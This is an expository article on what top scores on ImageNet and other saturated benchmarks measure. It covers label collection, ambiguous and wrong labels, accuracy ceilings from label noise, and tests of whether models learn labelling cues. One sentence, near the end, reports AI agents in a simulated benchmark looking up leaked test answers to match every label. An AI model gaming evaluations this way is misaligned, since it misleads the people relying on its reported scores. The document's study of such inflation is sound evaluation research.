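# Predicting human labels: what top scores on ImageNet and other saturated benchmarks measure

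## How ImageNet's labels were made and what a score on them counts

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) introduced ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A subset covering 1,000 of its classes became the standard test of image recognition. Researchers show a model a fixed set of photographs and count how many of its answers match the recorded labels. A fixed test like this is called a benchmark, and the model's score is the share of its answers that match.

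One of ImageNet's test photographs shows a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a desktop computer. Each of these objects has its own class in ImageNet, but the photograph's label is "monitor", so a model that correctly answers "desk" gets no credit. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) asked a group of people to judge a list of possible labels for the picture and found seven valid: monitor, desk, desktop computer, computer keyboard, mouse, lamp and studio couch.

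An image's recorded label is the single answer the benchmark stores for it, whether or not that answer is right or the only right one. An image is confusable if two or more of the benchmark's classes are valid for it, or if people cannot reliably tell which class it belongs to. How the makers chose the labels doesn't matter for a clear picture of one zebra, but it does for the desk, because the score depends on which of seven defensible answers they recorded.

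### The task and the two usual scores

The task comes from a yearly competition that began in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe it in full in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images (exactly 50 per class) and 100,000 test images. Every image has one recorded label. The organisers kept the test labels private, so researchers usually score their models on the validation set, even though in most of machine learning a validation set is for tuning a model before the final test.

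Top-1 accuracy is the share of images on which the model's first answer equals the recorded label. The validation set has 50,000 images, 50 per class, so one percentage point is 500 images and a whole class is a tenth of a point. Strong models have scores that are close together. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, tested two of the best supervised classifiers, meaning models trained directly on the benchmark's training labels. On the 48,114 images that show any ImageNet class, EVA-02 matched 91.33% of the recorded labels and EfficientNet-L2 matched 89.82%, a difference of about 730 images.

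The competition's organisers anticipated that an image might show several objects but have only one recorded label. They gave the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that shows both a strawberry and an apple, where an algorithm cannot determine which fruit to name. To address this, they used top-5 accuracy, which lets a model give five answers and counts it as correct if any of them matches the recorded label. From 2012 the competition used only this measure, because top-1 accuracy, which allows one answer, had ranked the entries in the same order.

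Allowing five guesses corrects for pictures with several objects, but it probably also excuses many other mistakes. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) looked at the images that a model gets wrong under top-1 but right under top-5. For the better models of the time, the first answer and the recorded label named two different objects in the picture in only about 20% of these cases. Their most accurate model, EfficientNet-B7, had 84.58% top-1 and 97.00% top-5 accuracy, a gap of 12.4 points or about 6,200 images. If a fifth of that gap is a fair correction for pictures with several objects, the correction is about 2.5 points. Much of the rest is probably credit for a second or third guess at the same object. According to Volkov and colleagues, papers on visual recognition still report top-1 accuracy most often.

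### From a word to a recorded label

ImageNet's makers started with WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a tree, with "whippet" below "dog". Each ImageNet class is one WordNet concept. For the competition, the organisers chose 1,000 concepts, none of them above another in the tree, which was meant to prevent overlap. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to make the task finer-grained, and the final list has 120 breeds.

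Deng and colleagues then sent each class's WordNet synonyms to several image search engines. They expanded the queries with words from the parent concept ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They put the average accuracy of such search results at around 10%, so they collected over 10,000 candidates per class on average and relied on people to remove the incorrect images.

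The annotators worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can do small tasks for pay. Each annotator saw a batch of candidate images with the definition of one class and a link to its Wikipedia page, and marked whether each image contained an object of that class. ImageNet's makers wanted varied pictures, so they told annotators to say yes even if the object was partly hidden, the scene was cluttered or there were many other things in it.

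In the last step, people voted on whether each image showed its intended class. ImageNet's makers kept an image only if it won what they call a convincing majority, which they set separately for each class. They first had at least ten people vote on each image in a sample, then used those votes to estimate how likely a label was to be correct for a given tally. Two yes votes and no dissent meant a 0.97 probability that the image showed a cat, but only 0.83 that it showed a Burmese cat. For the remaining images, they collected votes until the probability passed a threshold.

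Scores depend a good deal on how strictly images are filtered at this stage. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) followed the same recipe to build a new test set of 10,000 images, querying the photo site Flickr and then giving Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. When the team kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test set. Beyer and colleagues point to later work that traced the drop to a statistical bias accidentally introduced in the replication. Under either explanation, a detail of the cleaning step changed every model's score by more than the gap between most rival models.

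The desk photo was labeled "monitor" because a search for "monitor" returned it and several annotators agreed that it contained a monitor, which it does. No one in this process looked at the photo and asked what it showed. If a search for "desk" had returned it, annotators would presumably have agreed to that label too. They could reject a picture, but they could not move it to a better class, and they did not know what the other classes were. For confusable images, then, the search query mostly determined the recorded label. Volkov and colleagues say the same of ImageNet's images with several valid labels, and add that the label often does not name the most prominent object.

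A model that gets the desk "right" has predicted the output of a labelling procedure, which includes the search, the instructions, the annotators and the voting rule. The annotators only answered yes or no. Whether models learn patterns specific to this procedure is a separate question that needs its own tests.

ImageNet's annotators sometimes accepted the same picture under more than one label. The makers removed duplicate pictures within each class but not between classes, so if two queries fetched the same photograph and both sets of annotators accepted it, it entered the dataset under both labels. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports 29 such pairs within the validation set, identical to the pixel. A model that gives the same answer to the same picture can match at most 29 of those 58 recorded labels. Another 797 validation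 images have an exact copy in the training set, always under a different class. When Kisel and colleagues left those 797 out, the accuracy of the supervised classifier EfficientNetV2 rose from 85.56% to 86.51%, which implies that it had matched the recorded label on only about a quarter of them. We can't use the duplicates to estimate how often two queries would have led to different labels for the same picture, because the makers had already removed the duplicates whose labels matched.

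### What a yes vote is worth

Tsipras and colleagues reran the yes-or-no step to see how well it separates one class from another. They took 10,000 validation images, ten from each class, and pooled each image's recorded label with the top five guesses of ten models, which gave about 14 possible labels per image. Annotators saw grids of 48 images under a single class name and ticked the ones that contained the object, much as in the original procedure. Nine people saw each grid.

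Annotators ticked another label at least as often as the recorded one for nearly 40% of the images, and at least half as often for more than 70%.

This does not mean that 40% of the labels are wrong, since a picture can contain both a monitor and a desk, and both labels are then correct. But the pattern also holds for pictures in which annotators saw only one object. They often accepted as many as ten classes for that object, even though a single dog, for example, can't be ten breeds. The comparison may also be biased against the recorded labels. Each had already won a vote, in some cases by luck, so it will tend to do worse in a second one. The team checked for this bias by using five annotators per image instead of nine, which should make it worse, and the results barely changed.

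They then showed a new group of annotators the most widely accepted labels for each image together, and asked them to pick one label for each distinct object and say which object was the main one. People accepted far fewer labels for the main object this way. So a good part of the confusion came from how the original task was set up, and could be reduced by changing the task as well as by using better-informed annotators. Beyer and colleagues give examples of labels that seem acceptable when people judge them without seeing a better one, such as "quill" for a feather boa and "passenger car" for a school bus.

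Untrained people could not realistically choose among 1,000 classes for each of more than a million pictures, so ImageNet's makers asked them yes-or-no questions, which made a collection of this size affordable. In a sample of 80 classes from the original collection, independent reviewers judged 99.7% of the images correct. Russakovsky and colleagues found 5 errors in 1,500 of the competition's test images, which is the same error rate. Current estimates for the validation set are far higher. Volkov and colleagues put wrong labels at about 12%, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), which uses the same relabelling but accepts equivalent class names, puts them at 11.1%. Some of that gap probably comes from who checked the labels and what they compared each label with. For example, a reviewer who knows no more about snakes than the annotators did will miss the same mistakes.

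### Four kinds of trouble

**Several objects in one image.** In a sample of 10,000 ImageNet images, Tsipras and colleagues counted 2,156 with objects from more than one class. In 650 of these, most annotators chose something other than the recorded label as the main object. A typical case is a picture labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, in which the military uniform below it is more noticeable. Some of these images are simply cluttered, but the class list also includes things that naturally appear together, such as "car wheel" and "sports car". Among the "desktop computer" images that Beyer and colleagues examined, 87% also showed a monitor and 78% a keyboard. Kisel and colleagues show a picture labeled "computer mouse" that contains objects from at least 11 other classes.

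Some ImageNet classes are near-duplicates. "Sunglasses" and "sunglass" are separate classes, but the pictures in both show sunglasses. "Laptop" and "notebook" are also separate, though the original annotators sometimes got overlapping Wikipedia links for them. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to written class names, on the training images of these two computer classes. It classified 44.6% of the images labelled "laptop" as notebooks and only 35.8% as laptops. For several confusing pairs, Tsipras and colleagues found that no model they tried did much better than chance at telling the two classes apart. The two computer classes have 100 validation images between them, so a model that recognises every portable computer but guesses between the names gets about 50 images wrong, which lowers its top-1 accuracy by 0.1 points. To avoid these errors, it would have to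 learn which kind of picture each search query tended to return.

Some ImageNet labels are wrong because two species look alike. One validation image is labeled "Saharan horned viper", but the snake is a sidewinder, an American species that evolved a similar appearance in a similar habitat. Volkov and colleagues identified it only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Collecting more votes does not fix such errors, because the voters all make the same mistake. Kisel and colleagues hired an expert to check four classes from the weasel family, each with 50 validation images. The recorded label was correct for 34 of the mink images, 22 of the weasel images, 16 of the polecat images and one of the black-footed ferret images. Forty of the 50 "black-footed ferrets" are domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own in the benchmark.

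The ferret labelling error is systematic. It recurs on a recognisable kind of image, so a model can learn it. The training images for these classes also have many wrong labels. A model that answers "black-footed ferret" for every pet ferret would match at least 40 of the 50 recorded labels, while a zoologist who identified the animals correctly would match one.

Some ImageNet labels are plainly wrong. For example, a picture of a suspension bridge and a cliff is labelled "pier". Tsipras and colleagues found 150 images in their sample of 10,000 for which no annotator selected the recorded label. If that rate holds, the whole validation set has about 750 such images, though some may be hard cases rather than errors. A model can't learn to predict one-off mistakes, so they lower the scores of good models but do little to favour one over another.

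### Badly defined classes and mismatched image sets

Kisel and colleagues tried to correct individual ImageNet labels and found that some classes had no clear standard to correct them to. WordNet defines "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but ImageNet also has a "tabby cat" class, which in ordinary usage includes striped cats. "Tiger cat" can also mean a small wild cat of Central and South America. The "tiger cat" class contains pictures of all of these, as well as tigers, which have their own class. OpenCLIP classified 57.2% of the "tiger cat" training images as tabbies, 23.8% as tigers and 6.9% as tiger cats. Some of that is surely the model's error, but it correctly classified 99.2% of the images in the tiger class, so 23.8% is probably a fair estimate of the share of "tiger cat" images that show tigers.

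Some classes also ended up with images that didn't fit their WordNet definitions. WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, but the image search returned eyewear and annotators accepted it, so the benchmark has two classes for the same object. "Weasel" is defined so broadly that it includes mink, polecat and black-footed ferret, which have their own classes, even though the organisers had chosen the classes to avoid overlap.

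Kisel and colleagues list 151 classes in 48 groups where one class contains another, is a part of another, means nearly the same thing or usually appears alongside it. These classes account for 7,550 validation images, or 15% of the set. OpenCLIP scored 73.47% on them and 86.59% on the others. This gap somewhat overstates the effect of bad definitions, because the team began its search with classes that had a high error rate under another model, and such classes are likely to be hard for other reasons too.

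The last problem is that the training and validation images differ. ImageNet's makers collected the validation images up to three years after the training images, and the same method found different things on the web. The training images for "canoe" are mainly canoes, with many kayaks and other boats mixed in, but all 50 validation images are kayaks, which have no class of their own. OpenCLIP matched 48% of those 50 labels when the class was named "canoe". When Kisel and colleagues changed only the name, to "kayak", it matched all of them. In the class "planetarium", 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires, so a model's score on that class depends mostly on whether it labels that building correctly.

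## The highest score that inconsistent labels allow

The desk photograph is labeled "monitor", but a different search query could have given it the label "desk". When a label could have come out differently, even a perfect model will sometimes fail to match it, which limits the score a model can reach.

Suppose the labelling procedure records label y for image x with probability p(y|x). For a clear picture of a zebra, the probability of "zebra" is close to 1. For the desk, it might be 0.4 for "monitor", 0.3 for "desk", and the rest spread over the other valid labels. A model that answers "desk" then has a 30% chance of matching the recorded label, and one that answers "monitor" has a 40% chance. So the best policy is to give the most probable label every time. On each image this earns an expected score of max p(y|x), the largest of the probabilities, and for a whole benchmark:

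highest attainable accuracy = average over all images of max p(y|x)

Statisticians call the shortfall from 100% the Bayes error. With two classes, whose probabilities are p and 1 − p, it is the average of min(p, 1 − p).

For example, suppose annotators always agree on the label for 90% of a benchmark's images, and for each of the other 10% they choose one label 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. The highest accuracy a model can expect is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, or 96%. On a validation set of 50,000 images, the model would match the labels of all 45,000 clear images and about 3,000 of the 5,000 split ones. It would miss about 2,000 labels, and it couldn't predict which ones from the images.

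A model that gave the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40% would do worse, matching 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the split labels and 95.2% of all labels. Two annotators would agree with each other equally often. The limit for models is therefore higher than the agreement between annotators, though researchers often treat the two as the same. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who labelled examples with the same probabilities, and trained a simple model on their labels. On F1, a score that combines precision and recall, the annotators got 0.58 when measured against each other, and the model got 0.67 when measured against them. The model did better because it always gave the more probable label, which the annotators gave only most of the time.

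The 96% is a limit on the expected score, so a model can beat it by luck. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates expected accuracy, which uses the true probabilities, from realized accuracy, which uses the one label each item happened to get. Luck can raise the score more on a smaller test set. With 5,000 split images, the number of matches has a standard deviation of about 35, or 0.07 points of the total score, so 96.2% would already be suspicious. With a test set of 1,000 images, a model that follows the best policy would reach 97% about one time in 40.

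### When the recorded label is a majority vote

Now suppose the benchmark's makers ask many people about each image and record the most common answer. On the split images, a large crowd nearly always picks the 60% answer, so the image practically determines the label and the limit approaches 100%. With only five voters, the 60% answer wins 68% of the time, and the limit is 96.8%. The limit rises to 97.3% with nine voters and about 99.8% with 101.

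The images are just as ambiguous as before, and 40% of people still give the other answer. But a model that gives that answer used to get credit 40% of the time and now almost never does, so the score rewards predicting the majority. A single expert can't expect to do this perfectly. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared radiologists with the majority label of five others. The radiologists matched that label about 95% of the time when the five agreed, but only 63% of the time when the five split three to two.

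By contrast, more yes-or-no votes for ImageNet would have made it more certain that the desk photograph contains a monitor, but would not have settled whether to label it "monitor" or "desk". So the votes probably did little to raise the limit on scores for images with several valid labels.

### Random and systematic errors in the training labels

The training labels come from much the same procedure as the test labels, and they also contain mistakes. Whether a model learns those mistakes depends mostly on how they are distributed.

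With enough examples, a supervised classifier learns roughly how often each label goes with each kind of image. Top-1 accuracy counts only the classifier's first answer, which is the most frequent label. Errors in the training labels therefore do lasting harm only if they make a wrong label more frequent than the right one.

Random errors rarely make a wrong label as common as the right one. Suppose there are c classes, a fraction e of the labels is wrong, and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes. The right label then has frequency 1 − e and each wrong one has frequency e/(c − 1). These are equal when e = (c − 1)/c, which Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) call the tipping point in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. It is 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for 1,000. If every error in a class goes to the same wrong label, the tipping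 point drops to 50%.

These figures are for the case where every image in a class is equally likely to be mislabeled. Oyen and colleagues also tested errors that depended on what the example looked like. On artificial data, the most harmful arrangement significantly lowered accuracy when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong, because even at an overall error rate of 10%, nearly all examples of one kind can be mislabeled.

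ImageNet's 40 mislabelled ferret pictures are an example of this. They make up only 0.08% of the validation set, but "black-footed ferret" is probably the benchmark's most common label for pictures of pet ferrets, so a model learns to predict that wrong label.

In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) turned this distinction into a theory. For each example, they divide the right label's lead over each rival in the noisy labels by its lead in the true ones, and take the smallest ratio. If the right label is certain, but the noisy labels give it 60%, a rival 30% and a third class 10%, the ratio is 0.3. If the noisy labels always name a wrong class, the ratio is 0.

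If the ratio is above 0, training as if the labels were correct works, given enough data. The amount needed grows as the ratio shrinks, and their bound suggests that a ratio of 0.3 requires about eleven times as many examples as clean labels do. If the ratio is 0, they prove that no method that uses only the noisy labels can reliably recover the right answer, so the information has to come from another source, such as a zoologist.

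### Training on mostly wrong labels

In the best-known experiment on random errors, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept all the correctly labelled training images and added copies with labels drawn at random. They then tested the models on clean labels. Earlier experiments had replaced correct labels with wrong ones, which also left fewer correct labels to learn from. Adding copies separates the effect of wrong labels from the effect of having fewer correct ones.

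In one experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the training data included up to 100 randomly labelled images for every clean one. Some random labels are right by chance, so at that maximum about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, while each of the nine wrong digits got about 10. That small lead was enough for a convolutional network to reach 91% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, a larger network reached 85% with ten random labels for every clean one.

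They also tested uneven errors. Holding the noise at 20 added labels per clean one, they made one wrong digit more and more common until it was as common as the right one. They tried this with the digit a network most easily confuses with the right one, the digit it least easily confuses, and a random digit. In all three cases, accuracy stayed close to its level under even noise until the two labels were almost tied, then dropped steeply to roughly 50% at the tie. The theory predicts this drop, since training data in which both labels are equally common give no basis for choosing the right one.

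Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels only up to the point where the most common wrong label tied with the right one. Their wrong labels could depend on the digit but not on how the particular image looked. We can therefore infer little from this result about errors like the ferrets, where the wrong label is more common than the right one. Oyen and colleagues went past the tie, with all errors going to one wrong class, and accuracy on clean labels fell rapidly once more than half the labels were wrong.

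The models' accuracy fell as label noise increased, although the simple theory predicts that it stays flat as long as the right label is the most common. On ImageNet with five random labels per clean one, top-5 accuracy fell to about 70%, even though the right label was still about 200 times as common as any particular wrong one. On MNIST, the simplest network's accuracy fell to 40% at the highest noise level.

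The theory assumes that the model has learned the label frequencies exactly. Real training falls short of this, partly because data is limited. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten random labels, and about 10,000 when each came with 50.

The other cause is that networks learn by adjusting to a small batch of examples at a time. Rolnick and colleagues used batches of 128, which contain on average little more than one image from the clean set when there are 100 random labels per clean one. The adjustments caused by random labels roughly cancel, but only over many examples, so larger batches helped. The team also simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect, and accuracy then did not fall at all as the noise increased. So random errors make learning harder and more computationally demanding,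 but they don't change the answer that a model with enough data would reach.

### Estimating the limit from people's votes

In the 60/40 example we knew the probabilities, but a real benchmark usually stores one label per image, which doesn't reveal them. *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates the limit for two-class problems from soft labels, the proportions in which many annotators chose each answer. For each image, the method takes the share of votes that went to the less popular answer. The average of these shares is the estimate of the unavoidable error. If 45 of 50 people say a picture shows an animal and five say it doesn't, that picture's share is 0.1.

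The method needs neither a model nor the images. Ishida and colleagues applied it to submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR, using only reviewers' scores and the final decisions. They estimated the unavoidable error in predicting acceptance at 6.8% to 9.6%, depending on the year.

They also collected new votes for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing, and divided its classes into two groups. The estimated unavoidable error was 3.48%. A standard network scored against labels drawn from the same votes had an error of 3.85%, which left little room for improvement.

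When each image has only a few votes, the method underestimates how much people disagree about the labels. Three people who label a 60/40 image will all agree 28% of the time, which makes the image seem unambiguous. On average, the estimated minority share for such an image is 0.24 instead of the true 0.40, which would raise the limit in the worked example from 96% to 97.6%. With 50 voters per image, the average estimate is about 0.395, so the error nearly disappears.

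The bound that Ishida and colleagues proved on this bias was too weak to be useful. For 10,000 images with 50 votes each, it allowed the estimate of the unavoidable error to be off by as much as 0.557, although that error can't exceed 0.5. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, showed that the bias comes mainly from images close to a 50/50 split, which are rare in most benchmarks. For the same number of images and votes, and one way of dividing CIFAR-10 into two classes, they reduced the bound to 0.00276, or about a quarter of a percentage point.

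The same team's newer paper, *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026), extends the approach to two other measures used when one class is rare. Accuracy is a poor guide in such cases because a model can score close to 100% by always predicting the common class.

Many datasets have far fewer than 50 votes per example. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) studied GoEmotions, a collection of texts each labelled for emotion by about three people. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, different ways of correcting for the missing votes gave estimates of the unavoidable error from 25.8% to 39.1%. The classifier Inoshita tested had an error of 38.8%, so depending on the correction, it had either reached the limit or was 13 points short of it. After also allowing for careless annotators, Inoshita concluded only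 that at least about a third of the classifier's error was unavoidable. Three votes per example are therefore too few for this method to show that a benchmark is exhausted.

### When a model scores above the limit

Ishida and colleagues also compared their estimates of unavoidable error with the errors of the best image classifiers of the time. They used CIFAR-10 and the votes in CIFAR-10H, which has around 50 people's answers for each CIFAR-10 test image. They divided the ten classes into two groups in four ways, such as animals against artefacts. In all four, the best model, a Vision Transformer, had a lower error than the estimated minimum, which should be impossible.

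They first suspected that the model had overfitted to the test set, so they also tested it on a version without near-copies of training images and on a new set built to resemble the original. The model's error rose on both, substantially on the new set, but stayed below the limit.

The better explanation is that the votes and the test labels came from different procedures. CIFAR-10's makers searched the web for each class, shrunk the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, and then asked people to remove the wrong ones. The people who voted for CIFAR-10H saw only the tiny pictures and had to choose among ten classes. This harder task led to more disagreement, which made the highest possible score look lower than it was. When Ishida and colleagues drew new test labels from those votes, the model's error rose to the estimated minimum or slightly above it.

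The main mistake in using such limits is to apply one computed from new annotators' votes to a model whose test labels came from another procedure. The limit holds only for labels drawn from those votes, because the image may contain information about the original label that the new annotators could not see or did not use.

In the 60/40 example, suppose half of the split images have a visible cue to the search query that found them, such as the plain white background of a shop's product photo. The first label occurs on 90% of the images with the cue and 30% of those without it. That is still 60% overall, and annotators who ignore the background would still split 60/40. But a model that has learned the cue can predict the first label when the cue is present and the second when it is absent. It would then match 90% of the labels in one half and 70% in the other, or 80% on average. This raises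 its limit on the whole benchmark to 98%, two points above the limit computed from the votes.

The extra information may also be less artificial. A CIFAR-10 model, for example, may have become better than people at recognising very small pictures because it trained on labels that came from searches for full-sized ones. The score alone doesn't show whether the model has done this or has learned which pictures a search engine tends to return for each term.

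Ushio and colleagues (2025) partly correct for the mismatch. They use the votes only to rank the images from least to most likely to belong to a class. They then find the probabilities that best fit the benchmark's own recorded labels without changing that order. On CIFAR-10, this gave far more plausible limits than the raw votes did.

The ranking is essential because probabilities can match the overall label frequencies and still be useless. If a benchmark has two equally common classes that never overlap, assigning 0.5 to every image matches the frequencies but implies an unavoidable error of 50%, when the true figure is zero. The correction also can't recover a cue that is missing from the votes. Two desk photographs with the same votes get the same probability, even if only one has the white background.

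Checking how many labels are correct gives a different kind of limit. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished, estimates that its labels are 99.3% accurate on 62.3% of the test set and 93.5% accurate on the rest, which averages to 97.1%. It notes that a score much above this "would mean agreeing with labeller error". The best model scored only 86.13%, and the estimate rests on 197 clips that one person checked. But the reasoning is sound, and it shows why a higher score can be a worse sign than a lower one. A model that always gave the true answer would score about 97.1%, and a model could score higher only through luck, knowledge of the test labels, or having learned the labellers' mistakes.

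A score above the limit is therefore a warning sign, which Inoshita says may point to a badly estimated limit, leaked test labels or a mismatch between procedures, but not to superhuman performance. When Dai and colleagues gave AI agents access to the test answers of a simulated benchmark, agents could get every recorded label right by looking them up. The same answers still scored below the limit when measured against the true probabilities, which the team knew because it had built the simulation.

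Some benchmarks now deliberately limit scores. Dai and colleagues describe one, CapBencher, that randomly records one of several valid answers as the correct one, so a score above the known limit reveals overfitting to the test set.

For an ordinary benchmark, two checks help find the cause of the excess. One is to redraw the test labels from the annotators' votes, as Ishida and colleagues did. If the excess disappears, it depended on the original labels, but either leaked labels or cues to the labelling procedure could explain that. The other is to collect new images and label them by the original procedure. A model keeps its advantage on the new images if it learned the procedure, but loses it if it memorised the old labels.

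A model that scores below the limit may still have the same problem. In the example with the white backgrounds, suppose a model gets 1,000 of the 45,000 clear images wrong but uses the cue to match the labels on 4,000 of the 5,000 split ones. It scores 96%, the same as a model that gets every clear image right and has never learned the cue.

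## Testing whether a model recognises the object or predicts the recorded label

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 images that could each correctly be labelled A or B, and its makers recorded A for 60 and B for 40. A model that picks between the two at random matches about 30 of the A labels and 20 of the B labels, so it scores about 50%. A model that always answers A scores 60%. A third model uses a cue to the search query that found the image, such as a white background. Of the 50 images with a white background, 45 are labelled A, and of the 50 without one, 15 are. This model answers A for the first group and B for the second, so it matches 45 + 35 = 80 labels and scores 80%.

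All three models recognise the images equally well, since every answer names something in the picture. Their multi-label accuracy, the share of images on which the first answer is one of the valid labels, is 100%. Their top-1 accuracy differs only because some models are better at predicting which valid label the makers recorded.

| Model | All 100 images | The 60 recorded as A | The 40 recorded as B |
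| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers A | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Uses the cue | 80% | 75% | 88% |

A model with no information about the recorded label answers A equally often for both groups, so its accuracies on the two groups add up to 100%, as in the first two rows. In the third row they add up to 163%. A model can get a high accuracy on one group by always answering A, so that accuracy alone doesn't show that it has this information.

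Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gave real models a cue of this kind. They were studying how best to test multimodal language models, general models that take images and text and answer in text, without specific training on the benchmark's labels. They sent ImageNet pictures in batches of ten and asked for one class name per picture. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched 75.8% of the recorded labels when each batch was a random mixture, and 86.0% when all ten pictures in a batch had the same recorded label. Both tests used the same 6,250 pictures, but the grouping in the second gave the model a cue, and it often gave one answer for the whole batch.

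The team also had new labels for these pictures, for which trained annotators had listed the valid classes. The cue raised GPT-4o's score on the new labels only from 80.8% to 84.6%, a gain of about 4 points, compared with about 10 on the recorded labels. GPT-4o scored higher on the new labels without the cue, but higher on the recorded labels with it.

In ordinary testing nobody groups the pictures by label, so a model can find such a cue only in the photograph itself.

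### A random choice among the valid labels

Beyer and colleagues looked for this in 2020, using the lists of valid labels they had collected from annotators. For each class, they calculated how often a model would match the recorded label if it always picked one of the image's valid labels at random. They called this model the unbiased oracle. On an image with k valid labels, it has a 1/k chance of a match, so it would answer "monitor" for the desk photograph one time in seven.

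They then excluded the classes on which the oracle scores 90% or more, and the fine-grained animal classes, where annotators make many mistakes. That left 253 classes. Some are near-synonyms, such as "bathtub" and "tub", and others are objects that often appear together, such as hammers and nails.

On "desktop computer", the oracle scores 29.9%, while Noisy Student and Assemble-ResNet152, two of the best models of the time, both scored 71.1%. These percentages fit a group of 45 images, on which the oracle would match the recorded label 13 or 14 times on average and each model matched it 32 times. The models' count is about six standard deviations above the oracle's average, so luck can't explain the difference.

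Beyer and colleagues reasoned that if the labelling procedure favoured none of the valid labels, no model could be more accurate on a class than the oracle. Models that beat the oracle must then have learned the procedure's biases.

This is true of a whole set of images but not of a single class. The model that always answers A scores 100% on the images recorded as A, twice the oracle's score, even though it has no information. Similarly, a model could match every "desktop computer" label by giving that answer for every picture that contains one, but it would then lose matches on pictures labelled "monitor" or "desk".

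Models do make trade-offs like this, and a change in training can shift them. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) trained the same network on ImageNet several times, varying the minimum size of the crops taken from each training photograph. When smaller crops were allowed, the network predicted "sunglasses" more often and "sunglass" less often on images of both classes. Its top-1 accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 63% to 47%, or by about eight of the class's 50 images. Yet the setting that allowed the smallest crops gave the highest multi-label accuracy on that class.

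Across the 50 classes that lost the most, top-1 accuracy fell by about 5 points but multi-label accuracy fell by only about 1, so most of the loss came from the network preferring a different valid label. Some of the loss came from real errors, though. A small crop of an image labelled "academic gown" may show only the mortarboard, and after training on enough of these crops, the network becomes more likely to predict "academic gown" even for a mortarboard on its own.

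Looking at all 253 classes together avoids most of this problem, because a model can't favour every label at once. Beyer and colleagues sorted each model's class accuracies and plotted them as a curve. The curves of the best models, including Noisy Student, lay above the oracle's, so their average accuracy across the classes was also higher. Their gains over the oracle on some classes therefore outweighed any losses on others.

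It is harder to say how much of this is new. VGG-16, a network from 2014, already matched 60% of the "desktop computer" labels, about three quarters of the way from the oracle's score to that of the best models of 2020. It scored below the oracle on "muzzle", "cucumber" and "swing", but it hadn't necessarily learned less about the labels. VGG-16 often misidentifies objects, which the oracle never does, and those mistakes could hide what it had learned.

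A model can also beat the oracle without any subtle cue, just by learning which label ImageNet usually records for a combination of objects. According to Beyer and colleagues, 12% of the "swing" images, or about six pictures, also show a chain. Suppose only one "chain" image shows a swing. Then six of the seven pictures that show both are labelled "swing", and a model that always answers "swing" for such pictures matches the label on 86% of them, against 50% for the oracle.

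A model could also reach the same score through what most people would call recognition. A photograph found by searching for "swing" probably has a swing as its main subject, so the model could match the label just by naming the most prominent object.

### When the recorded label is not the main object

Tsipras and colleagues tested whether models just name the most prominent object in an image. They used the 650 images for which most of their annotators had chosen a main object other than the recorded label. A model that names the most prominent object should do badly on these, but the models in the study still matched the recorded label much more often than they would have by choosing among the objects at random.

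Pictures labelled "pickelhaube" often show a military uniform that stands out more than the spiked helmet, but the helmet is much less common in pictures labelled "military uniform". A model that predicts "pickelhaube" whenever it detects the helmet will therefore usually match the recorded label, even when the uniform stands out more. Tsipras and colleagues think models probably exploit this pattern, and they warn that doing so may not work in the real world.

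I would put it more mildly than that for this example, since the model still has to find the helmet.

 Recognition and knowledge of ImageNet's habits both contribute to the match.

The annotators were not experts, so they may also have misidentified the main object in some of the 650 images. If an image shows a Scotch terrier with a football and most annotators call the dog a toy terrier, a model that answers "Scotch terrier" seems to predict the recorded label rather than the label people chose, even though it has only identified the dog correctly.

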